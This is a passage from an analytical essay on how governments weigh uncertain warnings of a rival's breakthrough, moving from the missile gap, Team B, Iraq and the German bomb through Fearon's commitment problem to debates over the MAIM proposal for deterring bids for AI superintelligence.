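Even an official with no budget to defend may warn too readily, because a false alarm does little harm to the person who raises it. Suppose the president's intelligence chief would lose 1 (some credibility) by warning of a breakthrough that never came, and 50 (a career) by failing to warn of one that did. By the threshold formula, the chief should warn whenever the chance of a breakthrough is above 1/51, or about 2%. The president, in the first example of her choice, should defect only when that chance is above 14%.

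The chief's caution does no harm if she allows for it. In the earlier example, an alarm raised her estimate from 5% to 17%, and she defected. She was assuming that her service raised the alarm in 20% of cases where the fear was unfounded. If the true rate is 60%, there will be 570 false alarms for every 40 true ones, and an alarm should raise her estimate only to about 7%. She ought to keep the treaty, but she will break it if she still believes the rate is 20%. She may never find out about the mistake, because if she restarts her programme and the rival does nothing, the chief can say that restarting it deterred the rival.

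### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, after new Soviet heavy bombers appeared over Moscow, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of them by the end of the decade. The highest forecasts were as many as 800. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on the danger, and Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. U-2 photographs of Soviet airfields then showed far fewer bombers than expected. In February 1960, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 135 heavy bombers in the middle of that year.

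When Symington came to see him about missiles in August 1958, Eisenhower called the earlier bomber forecasts a "great error" that had led to mistakes in America's own programmes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. But the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which the estimator Howard Stoertz drafted in 1968, lists the missing bombers among the reasons analysts expected a large missile force. They presumed that the Soviets had cut back on bombers to build missiles.

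The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence then repeatedly estimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would have ready to fire. The table shows the estimates for about 1961, when analysts thought American bomber bases would be most exposed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | For when |
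|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| August 1958 | 500 possible | 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140–200 probable | mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | at that time |
| Deployed in the field | 4 | 1961 |

*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the estimate of August 1958, used figures of 100 and 500 missiles to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not as forecasts. According to a footnote, the analysts had "selected arbitrarily" both figures. They had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs.

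The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop had published similar figures that July, predicting that the Russians would have 100 missiles in 1959, 500 in 1960, and 2,000 by 1963 against 130 American ones. Phillips (1959), a retired Army general, repeated them in a magazine article, *The Growing Missile Gap*. He saw every reason to believe that the Soviets would reach these numbers, and warned that they could destroy the entire American bomber deterrent by 1961 or 1962.

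From early 1960 the analysts had little direct evidence of what the Soviets would probably build, so they estimated it partly from what a Soviet planner ought to want. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, completed that February, they calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple American bomber bases. They saw no sign of a crash programme but expected a substantial force, because they assumed that Soviet planners would want to exploit the bases' vulnerability. They did not foresee that Soviet leaders would pass up the opportunity to do so.

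By August 1960 the analysts still could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they disagreed about what this meant. The Army's intelligence chief thought the lack of evidence was important and warned that dismissing it would lead to "unrealistic over-estimation". But according to the CIA's history, the estimators held that missiles could have been deployed even without firm evidence of it. The Army and Navy expected 200 launchers in mid-1963, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700.

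### Who pressed the higher figures

The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, argued hardest for high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. In the February 1960 estimate, its intelligence chief dissented from the view that the Soviets would settle for a strong deterrent. The chief believed they wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force generals insisted that the Soviets could be hiding many missiles wherever U-2s had not yet flown, so the United States needed many of its own.

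Symington made a similar case to Eisenhower in a 1958 letter, complaining that Allen Dulles, the CIA director, had "heavily underrated" Soviet missile development (Office of the Historian, *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*). Symington and his former assistant, Thomas Lanphier, had earlier visited Dulles together. Lanphier was by then an executive at Convair, which was building the Atlas, the first American ICBM. Eisenhower replied that Lanphier could have heard only scraps of unevaluated intelligence from junior officers. The Spectator (1960) observed that Symington had done more than anyone else in public life to publicise the missile gap, and that he badly wanted to be president.

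Another Democratic senator, John F. Kennedy, won the nomination and campaigned on the missile gap. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles in July 1960, yet in October Kennedy still said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day does not think this was plainly dishonest, because the evidence was uncertain and Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force.

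The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association article, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

### What the satellites found

In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite began photographing areas that the U-2 had missed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, personally examined the photographs after taking office in January 1961 and found no sign of the expected launchers. In February McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.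 The Air Force still estimated about 50, until a satellite mission late in the year provided what Day calls definitive proof.

The Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely. The analysts concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and wait for a better missile. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reports that they put the first type on only four launchers, all at one site. The United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union throughout the supposed missile gap.

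Good photographs made forecasts much more accurate. In September 1961 most analysts expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250. In October 1963 American intelligence counted 105 to 120 operational launchers, excluding about 15 at the test range.

Kennedy now worried that other countries had believed him. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy sent Gilpatric to give a speech describing America's actual nuclear strength, and edited the speech line by line.

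The services' estimates fit their interests. The Air Force gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But the State Department had no missiles to buy, and its intelligence chief also leaned towards the high end of the range in February 1960. The lowest figure any agency gave that August for mid-1961 was 50, more than twelve times the number the Soviets deployed in the field. Interests may explain why the Air Force's figure was four times the Army's, but not why every agency's figure was too high. The lack of photographs and the shared assumption that the Soviets would want a large force early explain that better.

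The CIA analysts were also uncomfortable with their own numbers. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimates, dictated a note in February 1961 calling the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no figures, but felt the threat was too serious to leave them out. In an interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), Stoertz recalled that the agencies disagreed less at first, when they were only estimating how soon the Soviets could have an arbitrary number of missiles, than they did once they had to predict what the Soviets would actually do.

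### Team B and Iraq

By the mid-1970s, critics of American policy towards Moscow thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, make their own assessments from the same intelligence. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the best-known panel. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

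The panel expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the Soviets had already secretly deployed a system that could. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976, the year of the exercise. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet doctrine, which is harder to check than a count of bombers.

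The panel's organisers deliberately picked people who took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did. The members may all have been sincere, but picking them made an alarming conclusion likely before anyone had read the files. Financial motives explain little here, since the panel was not selling bombers.

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They judged that Iraq, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and specialists at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended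 in 1991.

Kaufmann regards the war as a clear case of leaders citing fear to justify a choice they had made on other grounds. He argues that senior officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein from early 2001 and began to campaign publicly for war in the summer of 2002. They presented him as impossible to deter, although the October estimate judged him unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked. Condoleezza Rice, who became Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that Iraq could not use weapons of mass destruction without bringing on "national obliteration". Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said after the invasion that officials had settled on these weapons as the reason for war because it was the one reason everyone could agree on.

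An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) puts less weight on deceit. It argues that the world's leading intelligence services misjudged Iraq, and that parliaments, journalists and research institutes then failed to question them. Kaufmann denies that the exaggerations came from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. This explanation fits the claim that Saddam could not be deterred, because officials went well beyond what the analysts had told them. It fits the claims about weapons less well, because the analysts were wrong about those too. A leader could therefore have wanted war for other reasons and still sincerely believed that Iraq was armed.

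### The German bomb

Fear of a rival's breakthrough also led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but here the warning came from people with little to gain. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and refugee scientists in the United States feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. One of them, Leo Szilard, drafted the warning letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939.

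In 1942 German officials judged that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept the research small. American investigators learned that Germany was not close to a bomb in November 1944, when they found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg, and later searches confirmed it. Work on the American bomb continued. Historians know of only one scientist, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left because the German danger had gone. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, later recalled that his staff had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

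The programme had started out of fear, but by then it continued for other reasons. The United States was still at war with Japan, whose fleet American planners had discussed as a possible target as early as May 1943. The government had also spent close to $2 billion, and some officials were thinking about how the bomb would affect relations with Moscow.

This case supports the sceptics only in part. The scientists who first raised the fear were sincere and had good reasons, so the case does not show that the fear was a pretext. But it does suggest that a false alarm can do more harm than the threshold formula implies if c, the formula's term for that harm, covers only the loss of the treaty. A president who restarts a weapons programme may struggle to stop it when the report turns out to be wrong, because by then other people want the weapon for other reasons.

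### The story of an AI race

Since 2024 the Manhattan Project has become a model for American AI policy. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the recommendation as part of a narrative that a race with China is already under way. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American programme could provoke it to race.

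Company leaders have helped spread the story that the United States and China are in an AI race, which America has to win because China threatens its democracy. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu describes this in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They argue that the biggest technology companies promote the race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that America has to win because of the threat from China, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

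The companies have an interest in the fear of China, since it gives the government reasons to regulate them less. Politicians have also cited China to argue against restraint. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China.

Some people who invoke China still support restraint. That month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, provided that American companies kept their lead over China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

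Chinese commentators replied that both camps wanted the same thing. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), industry analyst Ma Jihua argues that American companies want others to slow down while they continue. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls talk of runaway AI a cover for investors' interests. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a foreign ministry spokesman also condemns "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

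Both articles appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper published by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. The Chinese government would gain if Washington came to see the danger as invented and relaxed its export controls. Qi concedes that the American anxiety is "not unfounded", because Chinese models have nearly caught up.

Zhou Mi, a trade researcher and one of Qi's experts, thinks instead that Americans are afraid because they expect others to do to them what they would do in the same position. If so, the fear is mistaken but sincere, and it would persist even if nobody profited from it.

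Critics of the race story have shown who benefits from it, but knowing the companies' motives does little to establish whether China is close to a breakthrough or is trying for one. The critics' explanation is also hard to test if it covers every position. When the head of one company opposes regulation, the head of another asks for a slowdown, and critics say both are protecting American dominance, it is unclear what either could have said that the critics would accept as sincere.

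### Interested warnings and sincere fears

People who play down a threat can also have other motives. Symington accused the Eisenhower administration of lowering its figures for Soviet missiles to save money. Phillips also suspected that officials were playing down the danger to avoid demands for more military spending. Eisenhower did want to limit the budget, but he was also closer to the truth about the missiles than Symington or Phillips. An observer in 1960 who judged by motives alone could have dismissed either side.

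People can also appeal to fear when the danger is real. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long tradition in both American parties of winning support through fear, using China and climate change as examples. Climate change is a real danger, whatever the motives of the politicians who warn about it.

A leader who acts on an inflated warning may believe it completely. Gilpatric was convinced that the missile gap existed until he saw the photographs. An air force may exaggerate a threat for the sake of its budget, a newspaper may repeat the figure, and a president may then break a treaty out of honest fear. Her defection would be defensive even though the warning began with someone who wanted to sell missiles. A sincere promise from the rival would not help much, because her own advisers have misinformed her. Better evidence would correct the mistake, as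 it did in 1961.

The sceptics' claim that the fear is usually exaggerated is harder to support. The missile gap and Iraq are famous because the warnings were wrong, so a list of such cases cannot show what share of all warnings are wrong. A fair count would also include warnings that proved correct and cases where intelligence services underestimated a rival and gave no warning. Kaufmann thinks most of the conditions behind the Iraq failure are built into American politics, but he still cautions against predicting the future from a single case.

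Suppose the president learns that the source invented the report on her desk. She has learned that her service is unreliable but nothing new about the rival, so her estimate should return to the 5% she started with, not to zero. Since 5% is below the 14% threshold, she keeps the treaty. With the larger stakes, she would defect even without an alarm, so proving the warning false would not change her decision.

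## The view that the fear is often justified and should be acted on

A president who keeps a treaty after learning that her source was a fraud may still be making a mistake, because her rival could be close to a breakthrough that no source has reported. People who want governments to act early argue that intelligence services miss real programmes as well as report ones that do not exist, and that missing a real one can do irreversible harm. Some add that a promise from a rival about to become much stronger cannot be relied on, even if the rival is sincere when making it.

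### Forecasts that were too low

In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably complete an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft detected the fallout within days, but few people knew about it, and on 20 September the CIA issued a memorandum that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

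The error came partly from underestimating the Soviets' uranium supply. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought they had so little good ore that they might need 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviets found enough in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, and their spies at Los Alamos supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War of 1991, later recalled that analysts had told him before the war that Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a nuclear weapon. After the war, inspectors found a much larger programme than expected, and estimates of how long Iraq had still needed ranged from about one year to three. The planners of the air campaign had started with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors found more than twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with large electromagnets.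 The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project and then dropped it as inefficient, and Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it.

President George H. W. Bush told troops in November 1990 that people who thought Iraq was years away from a nuclear weapon might be seriously underestimating the danger. The warning suited him, since a poll had just shown that Americans found the nuclear threat the most persuasive reason offered for war. But after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash programme to build one bomb from reactor fuel under international safeguards. Anyone who dismissed the warning because of Bush's motives would have been wrong about the programme.

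In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American defence secretaries' forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, from 1962 onwards, with the forces the Soviets later deployed. In roughly fifty comparisons, the actual force usually exceeded even the top of the forecast range. Robert McNamara said in 1965 that he saw no sign of the Soviets seeking a strategic force as large as America's. By 1972 the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBMs, and the United States had 1,054.

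Critics objected that Wohlstetter had started counting just after the missile gap, and so had left out the years of gross overestimates. Errors in one direction may have contributed to later errors in the other. Analysts who had predicted hundreds of missiles that never appeared had reason to be cautious the next time, and officials whom Iraq had surprised in 1991 were more willing to believe the worst in 2002. Cheney told his story about the earlier underestimate in August 2002, while arguing that Iraq would soon have a bomb.

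These cases, like the famous false alarms, cannot show how common such errors are, but they show that a lack of warnings is weak evidence that a rival has no programme. Rivals also sometimes cheat on a large scale, as the Soviet Union did after signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons. But none of the three surprises gave the rival a decisive capability. The United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs in August 1949, and it had years to respond to the Soviet missiles of the late 1960s. The case for acting early is stronger for a weapon like the one the president fears, which could leave her country unable to respond.

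### A promise that nobody can enforce

If the president's rival promised never to use its new weapon against her, she would have to ask why it would keep its word once it had the weapon. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why wars happen at all, since they harm both sides and there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason the two sides may fail to reach such a settlement is that neither can trust the other to keep to it later.

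Fearon doubts that fear of each other alone would often keep two states from reaching the better outcome of a stag hunt, because they could talk. But talking does not help in his account of preventive war, where both sides know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and neither is bent on conquest.

An example with invented numbers shows how they can still end up fighting. Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region, and each values every year at 90% of the one before. Having all of it for good is then worth 10. A war would settle the matter permanently and do the declining state damage worth 1. That state has an even chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to it. If it waits a year, its chance falls to 20%, and fighting will be worth only 2 − 1 = 1. The rising state will then leave it 0.1 a year, just enough to keep it from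 fighting. Even if the rising state gives up all of the first year's benefit, the declining state gets 1 for that year and 0.9 for all the later ones. That total of 1.9 is less than the 4 it expects from war, so it attacks at once.

Both states would prefer to split the benefit equally forever, which would be worth 5 to each. But after a year the rising state could take 90% without a war, and both know that it would have no reason to take less. Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack.

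In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid a war, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but did not cause the war by itself.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds large, rapid shifts in power behind three problems that look different: preventive war, pre-emptive attack when striking first gives an advantage, and disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to cede some small islands to Stalin largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. In the numerical example, a rise in the rival's chance of winning from 50%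 to 80% in a single year leads to war. The same rise spread over six years, at five points a year, would not, because the rising state could compensate the declining one for each year's loss out of that year's benefit.

Better evidence does not solve a commitment problem, and it can bring war closer. Sceptics hope it will calm an exaggerated fear, as satellite photographs did in 1961. But Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it became more certain. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

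One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to limit or give away the source of its new strength. For the president's rival, that would mean closing the programme where she could see it, because no promise about how it would use the weapon could be enough.

The declining state also has no motive for war if its losses from fighting would be large enough. In the example, if those losses would exceed 4, it would do better to accept whatever the rising state left it. Losses in a war between nuclear powers would probably be far greater than that. A declining nuclear power therefore has reason to look for a less destructive way to stop its rival's rise, such as sabotage. An essay on the website LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

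### When the programme is hidden

The rising state in Fearon's model grows stronger without deciding to, as a country does when its economy expands. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength, which a rival can deter. If the rival can see a military programme perfectly, it can threaten to attack as soon as work begins, and no state will start a programme that brings only an attack. If the programme can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret and confront the rival with the result. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

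The effect can be extreme. Suppose that a state loses 20 by running a secret weapons programme and gains 100 if it succeeds. Its rival has no intelligence on whether a programme exists. The rival can attack, losing 10 and ending any programme, or wait and lose 100 if there is one. The state would always build if the rival never attacked. Always attacking would deter the state from ever building, which would make the attacks pointless.

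In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. The rival attacks 80% of the time, which leaves a programme a 20% chance of success, so the state does equally well whether or not it builds one. The state builds 10% of the time, so the rival does equally well whether it attacks or waits. Nine in ten attacks therefore hit a state that isn't building a programme.

If the rival stood to lose 1,000 instead of 100, the state would build only 1% of the time, but the rival would attack as often as before, and 99 attacks in 100 would be mistaken. If the rival still stood to lose 100 but lost only 2 by attacking, instead of 10, 98 in 100 would be mistaken. Secret programmes become less common when the rival has more to lose from them or less to lose from attacking, but any given attack is then more likely to hit an innocent state. Real intelligence services know something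 about their rivals, so the true proportion of mistaken attacks should be lower, but it depends heavily on how much a state can see.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) applied similar reasoning to superintelligence in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It presents MAIM both as a prediction of what states will do and as an arrangement governments should strengthen.

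Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, which is another example of the commitment problem. A state that lost control of its system would also endanger everyone else, so rivals have a reason to intervene whether they expect the project to succeed or to go wrong. They can also do so, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

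Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter a bid for dominance through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development with full autonomy and design their own successors. Research in which people only use AI as an aid does not count. A state that achieved a recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. They argue that rivals could regard the attempt as an act of war, and that threatening to stop it would be self-defence.

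A state that detected such a bid would respond in stages. It would start with spying and warnings, then covertly interfere with the project, then launch open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Each stage would show the rival how seriously the state took the matter and leave some time for talks before the next.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to keep the peace because no state would gain by starting a project that its rivals would disable. They want governments to discuss in advance which activities are unacceptable, build data centres away from cities, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat could lead to inspection, since states rarely open their laboratories without a strong reason. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

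MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens action before a project succeeds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when the nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage can stop a project, they say, even if nobody finds out who was responsible. That is true, but it does not fit well with the idea of using small acts of sabotage as warnings, because a company that thinks its training run failed by accident will not change its plans.

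### Whether a rival would see the bid in time

The hidden-programme game suggests that such a threat works well only if states can see the programme they are threatening. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to track. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of two American administrations with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying to follow a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its work, so monitoring may itself raise tensions.

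Poor visibility into a rival's progress can lead a government to act on a false alarm or miss a real breakthrough. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence and ordering sabotage. They might equally miss a new design that puts China far ahead. Like Schelling's homeowner and burglar, each government would also be tempted to attack first for fear that the other would.

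Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that a government that feared a breakthrough and could see little of its rival's work would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, which at least offers it smaller steps and a way to talk. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but the programmes would still be just as hard to see.

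Critics also doubt that there is a clear point at which to act. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and finds that it falls short. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, and they think that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold.

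The comparison is imperfect, because a country knows when its power grid has failed. A recursion may develop gradually inside a company's laboratory, as AI systems take over more of the research and people check less of it. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could keep expanding its computing capacity in steps each too small to give China a reason to intervene.

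### Threatening a nuclear power

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat is believable. According to Mazarr's later summary of their case, neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

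Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A better answer to the objection is that states would start with milder measures. Governments already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war, so a threat to disrupt a training run is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a data centre. But it is also less frightening, and a determined rival might put up with the disruption.

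Rehman and colleagues argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because it loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival sabotage it. In the hidden-programme game, if a programme costs 20 and success is worth 100, sabotage has to work more than 80% of the time before giving up becomes the better choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. In the example, if protection raised the total cost from 20 to 50 without making sabotage less likely to succeed, sabotage would have to work only half the time to make the programme a losing bet. But effective protection would make sabotage fail more often, so it could make the programme either a better or a worse bet overall.

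Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival that hardened its data centres and refused to talk would confirm its belligerent intentions. That resembles Acheson's remark that only the guilty would object to NATO. A state may harden its data centres because it is planning a bid for dominance, or because other states have announced that they might attack those centres. Mazarr recommends hardening as part of a less threatening alternative to MAIM, and so do Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. If Washington hardened its data centres on this advice, a Chinese analyst who accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning could mistake the hardening for a bid for dominance.

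### Three steps that can fail separately

Delaney gives personal estimates for three steps that must all happen for MAIM to restrain the United States. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). It must then delay the American programme by at least six months (60%). Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Treating the steps as largely independent gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

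| Outcome on Delaney's estimates | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not act effectively | 28% |
| China acts effectively and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China acts effectively and the United States backs down | 25% |

The first step could fail because influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, or because they trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. Wildeford and Delaney raise another doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which is that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that Chinese analysts are as alert to this as American ones. They may well be right about the analysts, but leaders would still have to believe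 the analysts' reports strongly enough to attack another nuclear power.

Fearon has since written about AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even very capable AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together in an operation that nobody could test. He also objects to arguments that assume such systems could have any imaginable power. On that assumption, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on them everywhere, by force if necessary. The president's formula has the same weakness, since an unlimited loss would justify breaking an agreement on almost no evidence.

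The volume's editors point out that leaders could still attack because of a false belief. According to their summary of his chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of its actual state.

At the second step, China might hold back because it feared escalation or expected to catch up by copying American models. At the third, the United States might carry on at better-protected sites, or its leaders might see compromise as weakness. Delaney notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate. The 17% in the table covers several possibilities, from a race that continues under attack to a major war. On these estimates, an effective sabotage campaign would have a 40% chance of failing to make the United States back down.

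### Whether MAIM protects restraint

A threat of sabotage could protect the president's treaty by persuading her rival to keep it. The ability to carry out that threat would also change how she responds to an alarm. If her agencies can disable the rival's programme, acting on a false alarm does her less harm, because her own laboratories stay closed and the treaty may survive. A true alarm also does her less harm. Suppose that c, her loss if she acts on a false alarm, falls from 10 to 4, and that l, her loss if she acts and the danger is real, falls from 40 to 20. With L still at 100, her threshold for acting drops from 14% to just under 5%. She put the chance of a breakthrough at 5% before she had any warning, so she would now sabotage a rival that had given her no new cause for concern.

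She would be much more careful if she expected the rival to discover a mistaken act of sabotage and retaliate. With c at 60, her threshold would be 43%, and the alarm that raised her estimate to 17% would not be enough for her to act. MAIM is therefore most likely to produce hasty attacks when sabotage seems low-risk and deniable, and these same qualities make the lower steps of the ladder believable as threats.

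The threat may also deter her rival. Suppose it reduces the true chance of a breakthrough from 5% to 1%. With the same warning service, an alarm should then raise her estimate only to about 4%, just below her threshold for cheap sabotage, so she should leave the rival alone. But she cannot directly observe that the threat has worked. If she still starts from 5%, an alarm raises her estimate to 17% and she attacks, although about 96% of such alarms would now be false.

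Inspectors could correct that mistake by showing her that the rival's laboratories were idle. With such inspection, MAIM could make restraint safer, because she would act only against a programme that inspectors had found. Without it, MAIM makes a mistaken alarm more dangerous than it was under the treaty alone, since she would respond by damaging the rival's property instead of reopening her own laboratories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask for verification. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept it because of the threat of sabotage, so for some time each state would be able to attack the other's projects but not yet inspect them.

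## Did Soviet leaders believe the RYAN warnings, and did they act on them?

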